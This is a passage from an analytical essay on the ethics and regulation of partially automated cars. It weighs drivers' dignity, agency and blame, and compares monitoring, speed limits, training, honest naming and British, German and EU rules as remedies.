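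On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street near Houston, Texas, and crashed through the front wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, aged 76, and injuring her son-in-law. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system had been on. Within a week, Avila's family had sued him and Tesla, as Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*.

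The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, later found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator. This "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. On this evidence, the driver had operational control, and his account overstated the car's responsibility.

Awad and Levine warned that people might learn to use automation as an excuse. If courts accepted that drivers of partly automated cars usually lack control, some drivers would have a reason to say that the system was on, whatever they had been doing. Data from the car can disprove a false or mistaken claim, as it did here, but the position of the pedal does not show why the driver pressed it. He may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, which would deserve less blame than accelerating deliberately,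 although the damage to the house and the harm to the family would be the same.

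## What the arrangement does to the user's dignity and agency

The driver who hits the standing lorry might feel wronged even if nobody is injured, no prosecutor brings charges, and the manufacturer pays for both vehicles. They might feel this because a company used them as its safety device, or because everyone treated them as if they were in charge of something they could not control. These complaints concern the driver's dignity and agency, and their strength depends on what those two words mean.

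### Two meanings of dignity

Immanuel Kant thought that people have special moral standing because they can act on rational principles and choose their own goals. He concluded that we should use humanity in any person "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Using people as means is normally harmless. For example, a customer uses a mason to build a house, and the mason uses the customer to earn money. Philosophers disagree about when someone uses another person *merely* as a means.

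Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, proposes that an agent does so if and only if two conditions hold:

- The agent uses the other person to achieve the agent's own ends.
- The agent does not, as a matter of moral principle, make this use conditional on the other person's consent.

The consent must be actual rather than hypothetical, and it must be consent to serving this end in this particular way. Consent based on deceit, manipulation or misunderstanding does not count.

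This definition depends on how the agent reasons as well as on whether the other person consents. Kleingeld imagines a dictator who picks people from a persecuted group for dangerous medical experiments. One of them sincerely consents because he believes the results will benefit humanity. The dictator still uses him merely as a means, like the others, because she would have gone ahead without his consent. The definition also doesn't cover all terrible behavior. For example, someone who lets a stranger drown behaves terribly without using the stranger.

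Dignity can also mean the standing to make claims on other people and to answer theirs, an idea from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If someone is standing on your foot, you could mention that it hurts, which would give anyone nearby a reason to help. You could also demand that the person move, which gives them a reason that depends on your authority to demand it. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, calls such reasons "second-personal" and connects them with rights, moral responsibility and the dignity of persons. On this view, we respect people by holding them to account and letting them hold us to account.

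Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, applies Darwall's idea to machines, mainly weapons. A machine cannot recognise anyone as a moral equal or respond to blame with a justification or remorse. A driver who demands to know why the car did not react to the lorry therefore has to address the car's designers.

A company could respect dignity in Kant's sense while violating it in Darwall's. For example, it might obtain every driver's informed consent, then refuse to explain anything after a crash.

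### Agency and the feeling of agency

To exercise agency is to act on one's own reasons, a capacity that Battaglia explains with Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control.

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action. People can have this feeling without having control, as when a pedestrian presses a crossing button that has no effect. They can also act for good reasons with little sense of agency, as a driver may when slowing down outside a school out of habit.

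There are four arguments that partial automation wrongs users by offending their dignity or restricting their agency. Most of the premises come from the literature, but the complete arguments are largely reconstructions.

### The user as a shield

1. It is wrong to use people as means without making this conditional on their genuine consent.
2. The manufacturer keeps a human in charge partly so that someone else will be liable when the system fails.
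3. The manufacturer would do this whether or not users genuinely agreed to it.
4. Therefore the manufacturer wrongs users by using them merely as means.

This is a reconstruction that joins Kant's principle to Elish's account of operators who take the blame and so protect the technology. It faces a difficulty, because Elish holds that a moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it. In one of Kleingeld's examples, a woman at a music festival sits down in the dark on what she takes to be a large bag but is really an unconscious man. She is not using him as a means in Kant's sense, because he plays no part in her reasoning. Similarly, a company that benefits when drivers take the blame is using them as a shield only if this benefit was among its reasons.

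Manufacturers have an innocent reason to require a supervisor, since a Level 2 car cannot drive safely without one. Traffic law also holds drivers responsible, regardless of what manufacturers want. Tesla stated in its 2016 video that the driver was there only for legal reasons, but even that statement is ambiguous, because Tesla may have meant only that the law required a driver.

Better evidence would be a case where a company knew drivers could not prevent a certain kind of crash and could have prevented it cheaply by changing the car, but decided not to because the drivers would be liable. That company would be using its customers as a shield. The argument cannot show that manufacturers in general do this.

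### Misleading users about their own power

1. People genuinely consent to being used only if they understand what they will have to do.
2. The manufacturer relies on users to catch the system's failures.
3. The manufacturer encourages users to overestimate how easily they can do this.
4. Therefore users do not genuinely consent, and the manufacturer uses them merely as means.

Kant's example is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but does not intend to. The lender agrees to a loan but cannot agree to what the borrower is really doing, because the borrower conceals it. Likewise, a driver who believes supervision is easy agrees to a different job from the one they get. The first premise comes from Kleingeld, and the third from the criticisms of marketing by Banks and colleagues and by Mecacci and colleagues. None of them combines the two premises into an argument about drivers' dignity.

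A misunderstanding undermines a driver's consent even if the manufacturer has not lied. But Kleingeld's definition concerns the manufacturer's principles. If a company explains the car's limits clearly, checks that drivers understand them and refuses to activate the system for those who do not, it has made its use of drivers conditional on their consent, even if a few still misunderstand. It has not done so if it puts the same warning deep in a manual, mainly to protect itself in court.

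The argument does not apply to drivers who know how hard supervision is and use the system anyway. It also does not establish how many drivers hold false beliefs that their car's manufacturer encouraged.

### Demands that the user could not meet

1. To blame someone is to address them as a person who could have met a legitimate demand.
2. Users sometimes have no fair opportunity to prevent the harm.
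3. People blame them anyway.
4. Therefore those who blame these users go through the motions of holding them answerable while ignoring what gives the practice its point, and this insults the users' standing.

This reconstruction combines Darwall's account of demands with Hart's principle of fair opportunity. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin come close to the conclusion when they describe false public blame as defamation, but their objection does not depend on Darwall's theory.

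Of the four arguments, this one is the strongest for an attentive driver, because it doesn't depend on the manufacturer scheming or the customer being deceived. Holding people answerable involves listening to their answers. The attentive driver in the experiment by Beckers and colleagues had a very good answer, but it made little difference to participants.

Drivers may also have to answer for things that only other people can explain. The police may ask a driver why the car did not brake, even though only the engineers know. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, discusses the death of the pedestrian hit by Uber's test car in Tempe, and treats the absence of anyone to answer for it as a secondary harm. According to Parks, neither the algorithm nor any Uber executive could apologise in person. This seems wrong about the executives,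 who could have chosen to apologise. Since software cannot make that choice, the person in the driver's seat may be the only one left to question when a company's employees stay silent.

### Watching without deciding

1. People exercise agency in an activity by acting on their own reasons.
2. Supervising a partly automated system demands constant attention but leaves users almost nothing to decide.
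3. Paying this attention keeps users from pursuing other purposes.
4. Therefore the arrangement takes up users' time and attention while giving them little chance to exercise agency.

Much of this argument is already in the literature. George and colleagues call it a paradox that drivers must stay constantly attentive although their role in controlling the car is much smaller. An essay published by AIhub adds that a human in a moral crumple zone takes the blame after a failure and also does the corrective work that prevents most failures, while other people credit the AI with the resulting reliability. A driver who brakes for a lorry the car has missed thus improves the car's safety record. The further claim that this arrangement offends users' dignity is a reconstruction.

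Dull, attentive work is not undignified in itself. Lifeguards and night watchmen spend most of their time watching, and people respect them for it. Drivers of ordinary cars also have to pay constant attention. A private driver who finds it tedious to supervise an automated system can switch it off.

The argument is more convincing for people who cannot refuse to use the system, such as a delivery driver whose employer requires it. Elish lists harm to workers and consumers among the stakes of moral crumple zones. Such a worker may have to spend eight hours a day preventing a machine's mistakes, unable to choose when to use it or to correct its design.

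### Choosing goals and controlling movements

Choosing where to go and why may matter more to drivers than operating the pedals. In 2020, fourteen experts appointed by the European Commission wrote that automated vehicles should protect people's capacity to decide about their movements and to pursue their own idea of a good life. Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, separates these two kinds of autonomy into control over how the vehicle gets to its destination and the freedom to pursue one's goals through travel. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, place the first at the tactical and operational levels of Michon's model of driving and the second at the strategic level.

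Automation can reduce people's autonomy in controlling a car while increasing their autonomy in how they live. A blind person who cannot drive would lose no control by using a fully automated car, and could get to work, see a doctor or visit friends without depending on someone else to drive. Other people could use their travel time as they liked, and might have more choice about where to live.

Controlling a car's movements can still be valuable to the driver. Santoni de Sio and Fossa point out that people express moral attitudes, such as patience or care for vulnerable road users, in how they drive, and that many enjoy driving. They conclude that concern for this kind of autonomy favours systems that share control with the driver, while concern for the freedom to pursue a good life favours full automation.

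Level 2 cars provide few of the benefits of full automation. Fossa notes that people who cannot drive manually would also be poor candidates for shared control. A supervising driver is also not free to read or sleep. But these cars can help people who already drive. Someone who finds motorways exhausting might visit distant relatives more often if the car did most of the steering. For that driver, giving up some control over the car's movements could be worthwhile. The complaint about watching without deciding covers only decisions made on the road and leaves out the decision to make the journey.

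The manufacturer also takes over some moral choices from the driver, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn that designers may have neither the right nor any special competence to make personal decisions for users. However, the cyclist also has an interest in how much room the car leaves. In discussing unavoidable collisions, Santoni de Sio and Fossa suggest that public institutions, rather than individual drivers, should have the final say on how to distribute such risks. The driver's dignity therefore does not require control over everything the car does, although it may give the driver, like everyone else, a claim to a say in the rules.

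### What experiments on the sense of agency have measured

Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, but the question interrupts the task, and people may change their ratings because they notice that the conditions differ. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) reviews this method and some less direct ones. In one, participants press a key, hear a tone a quarter of a second later, and use a rotating clock hand to report when the key press or the tone occurred. When people feel that they caused the tone, they perceive the two events as closer together than they were. This effect, called intentional binding, disappears if the movement was involuntary.

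Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants in an aircraft simulator changed course to avoid a conflict, using four levels of automation. The more the computer did, the longer the interval seemed between pressing the final button and receiving feedback, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. In a driving simulator, people reported less agency than when they drove manually, even when the system steered only if the car was leaving the road.

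But automation can also strengthen users' sense of agency. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while a computer helped. Their sense of agency rose with the level of automation and began to decline only when that level exceeded 90%.

A possible explanation from Wen and colleagues is that people's sense of agency depends partly on whether what happens matches their movements, but can depend even more on whether they achieve their goal. In a difficult game with delayed controls, players felt more in control when a computer ignored their mistaken commands than when it carried out every command. A good Level 2 system might have the same effect on a driver who wants to stay in lane. The comparison is imperfect because players kept moving the controls,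 whereas a supervising driver may do nothing for several minutes.

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on how people interact with machines, reports that people who followed coercive orders had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely. Those who gave the orders also felt less agency than when they acted themselves. These findings may be relevant to an employee who has to use a Level 2 car, and perhaps to the manager who requires it.

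The Delft simulator experiment measured how responsible participants felt, as well as how much in control. George and colleagues told them beforehand that they remained fully responsible for the car. Participants rated their own responsibility fairly high under both shared and traded steering, with no significant difference between the two. George and colleagues conclude that telling drivers about their responsibility was enough for them to accept it, even though the system may have made it harder to fulfil. This is plausible, but every participant received the same instruction, so the experiment cannot show how responsible they would have felt without it. One participant felt less responsible when the car could have completed the manoeuvre alone.

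Participants felt that the car understood their intentions better when they and the automation pushed against each other less on the steering wheel, but its controller followed a prerecorded path and could not adapt to them. Engineers can therefore make drivers feel that the car is cooperating by adjusting the steering forces. *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* indicates that the type of assistance also matters, since help with slowing down reduced the trade-off between driving well and feeling in control.

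### The defence of a benevolent illusion

If engineers can make drivers feel in control, perhaps they should do so whenever it saves lives. *Responsibility and the illusion of control*, a blog post from the European research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, describes a hypothetical future in which human driving is illegal but owners still seem to control their cars. If the owner brakes too hard, the car silently softens the braking. Owners who believed they were in control might feel more responsible, take fewer risks and accept that they should buy liability insurance. People who love driving would also keep something like the experience.

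The pedals of a Level 2 car work, so the equivalent illusion would be a driver's exaggerated belief in what supervising the car can achieve. A driver who thinks that watching the road will prevent every crash may watch it more carefully than one who has read the research on take-over times.

The evidence that a false feeling of control helps drivers is mixed. Wen and colleagues report that people monitor things they control more efficiently than things they don't. Drivers using cruise control braked more slowly in emergencies than drivers who controlled their own speed. But the drivers using cruise control had given up some real control, so their slower reactions do not show that a false feeling of it would help. Drivers who are confident they can stop might also wait another second to see whether the car will brake for a lorry.

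Giving drivers something real to do, like the shared steering in the Delft experiment, looks more promising and requires no deception.

A successful illusion would also cause trouble after a crash. Responsible Intelligent Systems asks whether the deceivers would come forward if someone took the blame for pressing the wrong button. If they kept quiet, an innocent person would answer for what the deceivers had done. If they told the truth publicly, other drivers would learn about the deception, which might then stop working.

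The most plausible defence of the arrangement relies on consent to a general policy. Patients can join a medical trial knowing that they may receive a placebo, and a car owner could similarly agree to let the car adjust their braking without notifying them each time. Kleingeld leaves open how far consent to a policy covers its particular applications. The arrangement would be easier to defend if the manufacturer also promised to reveal any adjustment after a crash. The owner would then know that their feeling of control could be misleading, so they would be under much less of an illusion.

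### Whether dignity adds anything to fairness and honesty

A sceptic could accept most of these complaints and still see no need to mention dignity, since it is enough to say that deceiving drivers is dishonest and blaming them for what they could not prevent is unfair. Santa Clara University's *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?* responds to philosophers who object that dignity has so many meanings that people on both sides of a debate can invoke it, as they have with care robots. The word can mean a status that depends on social rank, behaviour or accomplishment, or a worth that every human has.

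Defining "dignity" makes it less ambiguous. A driver who behaves badly may lose the dignity that comes from good behaviour, but remains someone whom others must not use merely as a means. The objection that the concept is redundant is harder to answer, because if a company misleads its customers about a car's abilities, we learn little by adding that it also offended their dignity.

Dignity is more useful for deciding how to remedy a wrong. Suppose the police publicly blame an attentive driver for a death, and an insurer then pays all the driver's costs. The financial burden is now fair, but the accusation remains. The driver still has a claim to a hearing, a public correction and perhaps an apology, which compensation does not satisfy. Someone could call this a matter of fair blame instead of dignity, but it would still be separate from the claim to compensation.

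In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka defends a larger role for dignity, arguing that handing high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade both the people who hand them over and those the decisions affect, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Susienka focuses on people with special obligations, such as judges and doctors. The argument is less persuasive for emergency braking, since a pedestrian wants the car to stop and is unlikely to mind whether a human decided to stop it.

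### What consent can settle

A well-informed buyer who has other options and freely chooses a Level 2 car has little reason to complain of being used, provided the manufacturer would have respected a refusal. Customers' willingness alone does not excuse the manufacturer. Kleingeld's dictator also had a willing victim, but would have ignored his refusal.

Consent also has limits. Kleingeld notes that, for Kant, people should not agree to sell themselves into slavery or to be accomplices in a deception. *Never Merely as a Means* argues that consent matters only for duties that depend on it. Other duties hold whether or not the person agrees. A duty not to sell cars with known and easily repairable defects might be one of them, in which case a buyer's signature would not release the seller from it.

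Agreeing to supervise a car also doesn't mean agreeing to be falsely accused. Drivers can agree to pay for damage that was not their fault, much as people accept the terms of an insurance policy, but their agreement cannot make an attentive driver careless. Fully informed consent therefore largely removes the complaints about being used as a shield and being misled, but not the complaint about impossible demands.

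### The claim of the injured bystander

The people outside the car usually have a stronger complaint than its driver, because they did not choose the system and may gain nothing from it. Parks observes that the risks of automated vehicles often fall on pedestrians, cyclists and couriers. If one of them dies, the driver's feeling of having been used seems minor by comparison.

Kant's ban on using people merely as means fits the driver better than the bystander. The manufacturer relies on the driver to achieve its ends, but only exposes the bystander to danger. Since people can be wronged without being used, as when someone lets a stranger drown, we can't use the ban to determine which of the two has suffered the greater wrong. On Darwall's account, the bystander also has a strong claim, because they can demand an explanation from whoever could have prevented the harm.

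This claim can be compatible with the driver's. Blaming a driver who had no chance to stop gives an injured motorcyclist the wrong answer, and makes it easier for people who know the right answer to stay silent. The two claims conflict when the driver was also at fault. George McGee, the driver in the *Benavides* case, may have had a legitimate grievance about how Tesla marketed Autopilot, but this would not reduce what he owed the couple he hit.

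### Excusing users without belittling them

If respecting people includes holding them answerable, excusing them can be disrespectful. We excuse small children because they cannot yet be responsible for much. Telling all drivers that nobody can expect them to watch the road would treat them similarly, and the claim would be false for the many drivers who do watch it.

Excusing someone for a particular failure does not imply that they are incapable of responsibility. Telling a driver "you had only one second" still treats them as a competent adult who would have owed a better explanation if they had had more time. Telling them "people like you can't pay attention" does threaten their standing, because it casts doubt on their abilities in general.

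An excuse that respects a driver therefore depends on what that driver knew and could do. It would cover someone who was watching the road when the car suddenly swerved towards a motorcyclist, but not McGee, who was looking for his phone. Holding him answerable for looking treats him as someone who could have left the phone on the floor.

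## Whether to repair the user's control or relieve the user of responsibility

If drivers have to answer for more than they can control, the remedy is either to give them more control or to make them answer for less. Repairing control means keeping the driver as supervisor and trying to make supervision work through attention monitoring, limits on where the system runs, driver training and accurate product names. Relieving drivers of responsibility means removing their duty to supervise, so that whoever controls the driving answers for it.

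A remedy can succeed only if it makes at least one premise of the illusion argument false. The premises are that (1) manufacturers and the law give users a duty to supervise the system, (2) users often cannot fulfil that duty, (3) the manufacturer helped to create this inability and knows more about it than users do, and (4) people still treat the user as the one in control when something goes wrong. Repairing the user's control mainly targets premises 2 and 3, while relieving the user of responsibility targets premise 1.

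### Reminding drivers to watch the road

Older monitoring systems measure the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and newer ones point a camera at the driver's face. A car that detects inattention gives an alert, adds others if the driver does not respond, and may finally slow down. IIHS rated 14 partly automated systems in March 2024. According to Automotive Fleet, IIHS wanted a car to give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, and a third kind or an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds. In one test, a driver looked away from the road while holding a foam block in both hands. Lexus's system began its alerts after 4 seconds and started slowing the car after 16. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that seven systems failed to give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds.

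At 100 km/h, a car travels about 111 metres in 4 seconds. If the driver looks away when the standing lorry is 110 metres ahead, even an alert as quick as Lexus's comes at about the moment of impact. Monitoring therefore can't prevent every crash caused by a lapse, but it may make lapses rarer and shorter, depending on what drivers learn from it. IIHS found that some drivers learned to do other things while still satisfying the car's checks.

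Two fatal crashes in 2024 show that monitoring systems can miss a driver's inattention. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speeds, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. KVIA (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found the monitoring systems had missed glances away from the road. Yet in IIHS's 2024 tests, Ford's systems came very close to meeting all the requirements for detecting inattention. The cars in the crashes were 2022 models, so their software may have differed from the version IIHS tested. One of the drivers was also drunk and using a phone, so that crash is a poor example of someone trying to supervise and failing.

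Making the alerts more sensitive could annoy attentive drivers. *Human Centered Non Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (2026) criticises existing systems for often applying one model to everybody, although people differ considerably in behaviour and physiological signals. Regulators are nevertheless relying more on monitoring. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new cars since 7 July 2026, the date given in *Driver-Net* (2025).

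IIHS has become slightly more optimistic about partial automation. In 2024, its president, David Harkey, compared the technology to heated seats. In July 2026, he said it can have a safety benefit, according to WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026). He still worried that it would encourage distraction, and the article gives no figures for the benefit.

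Monitoring could make premise 2 false for drivers whose attention drifts long enough for the car to detect it. It does not help an attentive driver whose car suddenly swerves, but a record of where the driver was looking could weaken premise 4 by showing that the driver deserved no blame. In a letter about the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB listed the lack of federal requirements for data recording among its safety concerns. The drawback for drivers is that a camera constantly observes them, and the manufacturer may hold the evidence.

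### Restricting roads and speeds

A manufacturer can also program a car to refuse automation outside the conditions it was designed for. This reduces the number of situations in which the driver has to rescue the car. Speed limits on the system may matter even more, because a slower car needs less distance to stop and takes longer to reach the obstacle. For a lorry 110 metres ahead on a dry road, with braking at 7 m/s² as before, the driver has the following time before braking must begin:

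| Speed | Stopping distance | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 35 metres | 3.4 seconds |
| 100 km/h | 55 metres | 2.0 seconds |
| 120 km/h | 79 metres | 0.9 seconds |

In the review by Zhang and colleagues, the average take-over time for Level 2 systems was 2.14 seconds. A driver who takes that long stops before the lorry at 80 km/h but hits it hard at 120 km/h. The speed limit makes premise 2 false in this case, although the driver is no more alert.

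CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise* reports that the NTSB criticised Ford for allowing BlueCruise at excessive speeds and recommended changes to reduce speeding. Restricting the system to certain types of road would probably not have prevented these crashes, since such systems are designed for highways. That restriction could have mattered in the *Benavides* case, where the car offered Autopilot on a road with a stop sign.

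These limits work best for conditions that the car can anticipate. Sparrow and Howard point out that a car can warn its driver before a motorway ends, but that a hailstorm or unexpected roadworks can quickly make a safe road dangerous. Giving drivers more time to react also makes journeys longer, and a car that travels much more slowly than the surrounding traffic may be a hazard itself.

### Training people to supervise

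The case for training rests mostly on expert opinion. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) reports on a workshop at which 11 specialists from universities, research institutes, industry and government discussed how to regulate automated driving. They agreed that driving tests are outdated because the tests examine how people handle an ordinary car. They proposed regular driver assessments that would change with a car's software, and more practice in simulators, as airline pilots have. They also wanted regulators to certify the safety of software updates, and manufacturers to build in backups for human failure.

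These proposals are sensible, but the participants did not rank them or present trials showing that they work. The paper also describes Level 3 drivers as having to stay vigilant at all times, which is stricter than SAE International's requirement that they respond to an alert. If specialists can blur this distinction, a short video probably won't be enough to teach it to car buyers.

Training is likely to help most with knowledge. A driver who has learned that the car may ignore stationary vehicles can brake early for a stopped lorry. Training is less likely to keep that driver attentive through an uneventful half hour. Sparrow and Howard think that even professionals such as pilots can only partly resist this loss of attention.

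Training could therefore make premise 2 false for drivers who lack knowledge, but not for those who cannot stay attentive. It takes time and money, and it could also increase the blame drivers receive. A driver certified to supervise automated cars will have trouble persuading a court that they did not know the risks, even if the course did little to improve their reactions.

### Tesla's names in California

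Naming systems honestly addresses premise 3, that the manufacturer contributes to users' inability, for example by encouraging them to expect too much. In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

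After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found that the names broke state law and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings in December but reduced the penalties, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to comply before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla could comply either by dropping the name "Autopilot" or by confirming that its cars did not need active human monitoring, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

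Tesla had already renamed its more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and by February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. The California DMV then announced that it would not suspend either of Tesla's licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

Tesla also sued to reverse the decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla said nobody could buy or use the features without seeing clear and repeated statements that the features did not make the car autonomous. Tesla also complained that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026).

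The lack of consumer witnesses is a fair reason to doubt how many drivers the names misled. But a regulator can reasonably act against a misleading name before anyone comes forward to say they believed it. Proving that many people relied on the same claim is difficult. In October 2026, a federal appeals court stopped buyers of "Full Self-Driving" from suing as a class because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

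Britain is going further by making it an offence, from 7 January 2027, to market a car as "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" or "automated" unless the government has approved it as able to drive itself. Offenders face fines and up to two years in prison, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026). "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which California accepted, would apparently break this rule because it contains a restricted term. "Autopilot" is not on the list, but a separate offence covers any marketing likely to make people think that an unapproved car can safely drive itself, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

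Renaming a system costs little, apart from the manufacturer's lost sales. It would probably have only a modest effect, because a driver who knows that the car needs supervision may still fail to supervise it. An accurate name would remove one of the manufacturer's contributions to the problem, and also the driver's best excuse for trusting the car too much.

### The case for removing the supervisor

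Sparrow and Howard think that attempts to repair the user's control will fail. They argue that someone supervising a car that is 99.9% reliable will soon stop paying attention, and may then need from 2 to more than 30 seconds to regain awareness of the situation. Drivers will also lose skill as they drive less. A car could monitor its driver and slow to a halt if they stopped watching, but this would remove most of the benefit of automation, since a person who has to watch the road might as well drive. They conclude that manufacturers should go straight to cars that need no supervision.

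They then argue against manual driving. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to endanger others, which is why the public supports laws against drunk driving. In their view, selling driverless cars is unethical as long as the cars are less safe than human drivers. Once the cars pose less risk to third parties, a human driver will be like a drunk robot, and driving manually should be illegal.

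The prediction that consumers would turn against systems that require supervision has not come true so far, and some of the Tesla drivers in Suryana and colleagues' study found supervising less tiring than driving. The evidence that such systems are dangerous is also incomplete, since the IIHS crash data do not show that the systems cause more crashes than manual driving.

The condition for replacing human drivers looks more realistic now than when it was proposed. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared human drivers with Waymo's driverless taxis in the same areas and years. They read descriptions of the taxis' crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The taxis' rate of such crashes per mile was 68% below the human rate in police records. Their rate of running into the back of another vehicle, as in the example of the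 standing lorry, was 91% lower.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to Waymo, because some people fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report. But it covers only one company's taxis in the areas it serves, and nobody can buy such a car to use on every road. In the same month, Harkey told WTOP that there was not yet enough information for broad conclusions about autonomous vehicles. The results support replacing human drivers with these taxis where they operate, but not a general ban on manual driving.

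Full automation makes premise 1 false, because a passenger has no duty to supervise. Premise 4 is also weaker, since few people would blame a sleeping passenger for a crash. But people who enjoy driving lose control over how the car moves, and a ban would force those who cannot afford a driverless car to find another way to travel. Full automation also doesn't help people who already own Level 2 cars and will go on using them for years.

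### Immunity for Britain's "user-in-charge"

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* relieves users of some responsibility without banning manual driving. The Act defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in an approved vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an approved self-driving feature is running. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. According to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, responsibility moves to the company behind the system, the "authorised self-driving entity", which may be the manufacturer.

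The immunity can continue after the user takes over. Suppose the car steers towards a cyclist, hands back control and hits the cyclist a moment later. The user commits no offence if the collision results from what the car did and the user, once in control, drives as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver. This is close to the principle of fair opportunity, since the user is not required to correct the car's actions instantly.

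The immunity has several limits:

- Handover: it ends when the car has properly asked the user to take over and the time allowed for the transition has run out.
- The user's condition: it covers the way the car drives, but not offences that concern the user's own fitness or qualifications to drive.
- Tampering: it does not apply if the user deliberately interferes with the equipment so that the feature runs where it is not approved, or knows that someone else has done so.
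- Parking and tolls: users can still commit an offence by leaving the car where it has stopped illegally or by failing to pay a toll.
- Proof: a defendant has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the time for taking over had not run out.

The British Act gives Level 2 drivers none of this protection. It covers only vehicles that pass a "self-driving test", which requires them to be capable of travelling autonomously in a safe and legal way. A car that depends on a supervisor fails. The Act therefore makes premise 1 false for people in more advanced cars, but the premise remains true for the driver approaching the standing lorry.

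This boundary could give a company whose car almost passes the test an unwelcome incentive to sell it as driver assistance, because its customers would then remain criminally responsible for the driving. The restrictions on marketing counter this incentive, since the company could not call that car self-driving.

The Act became law in May 2024, but the immunity is also not yet in force. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government has already introduced permits for automated taxi and bus services. It has also drafted safety principles that require an automated vehicle to drive as well as a careful and competent human, but Parliament must approve the final version, according to the trade association techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the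 government*.

### German and European rules

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. One requires a car to make clear at all times whether the human or the system is responsible for control, and to record this. Another requires manufacturers to design highly automated cars so that they almost never need to hand over control abruptly in an emergency. The commission wanted systems to adapt to how people behave, rather than requiring people to adapt.

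Clear allocation of responsibility helps a driver who is unsure whether the automatic steering is on. But a dashboard that displayed "you are responsible" throughout the journey would satisfy the rule on allocation and still leave the driver only two seconds to brake for the lorry. The rule on handovers is more relevant to this problem, but it applies to "highly automated" vehicles, which in German usage means roughly Level 3. A Level 2 car that fails to detect a lorry may never hand over control. The commission's rules are also ethical guidance rather than binding law.

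The European Union's new product liability directive covers Level 2 cars. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, counts software as a product and can cover defects introduced by an update. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect if the technology makes one too difficult to prove. They must consider how people will foreseeably use a product when judging whether it is safe enough. The preamble gives a lapse of concentration as an example of foreseeable misuse.

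The directive is more generous to bystanders than to drivers. If a defect and the driver's carelessness together injure someone in the lorry, the manufacturer's liability to that person is not reduced because of the driver's carelessness, though the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the compensation from the driver afterwards. In the *Benavides* case, by contrast, the plaintiffs could not collect the driver's 67% share of the compensation from Tesla. Under the directive, a careless driver who is injured may receive less, or nothing.

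| Rule | Does it cover Level 2? | What changes for the Level 2 driver |
|---|---|---|
| British immunity for users-in-charge | No | Nothing |
| British marketing restrictions | Yes | Less misleading advertising |
| German rule on clear allocation | Yes, as guidance | Less confusion about who is in control |
| German rule on abrupt handovers | Not directly | Little, especially if the car gives no warning |
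| EU product liability directive | Yes, for products new to the market | A better claim against the manufacturer, but no protection from prosecution |

The rule that most directly relieves users of responsibility does not cover Level 2 systems. The binding rules that do cover them deal with marketing and money, and none removes the driver's duty to supervise.

### A dilemma about control

Full automation may relieve the driver of responsibility only by moving too much control elsewhere. Mecacci and colleagues develop this worry by considering three ways for automated cars and people to share the road safely, which they take from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids.

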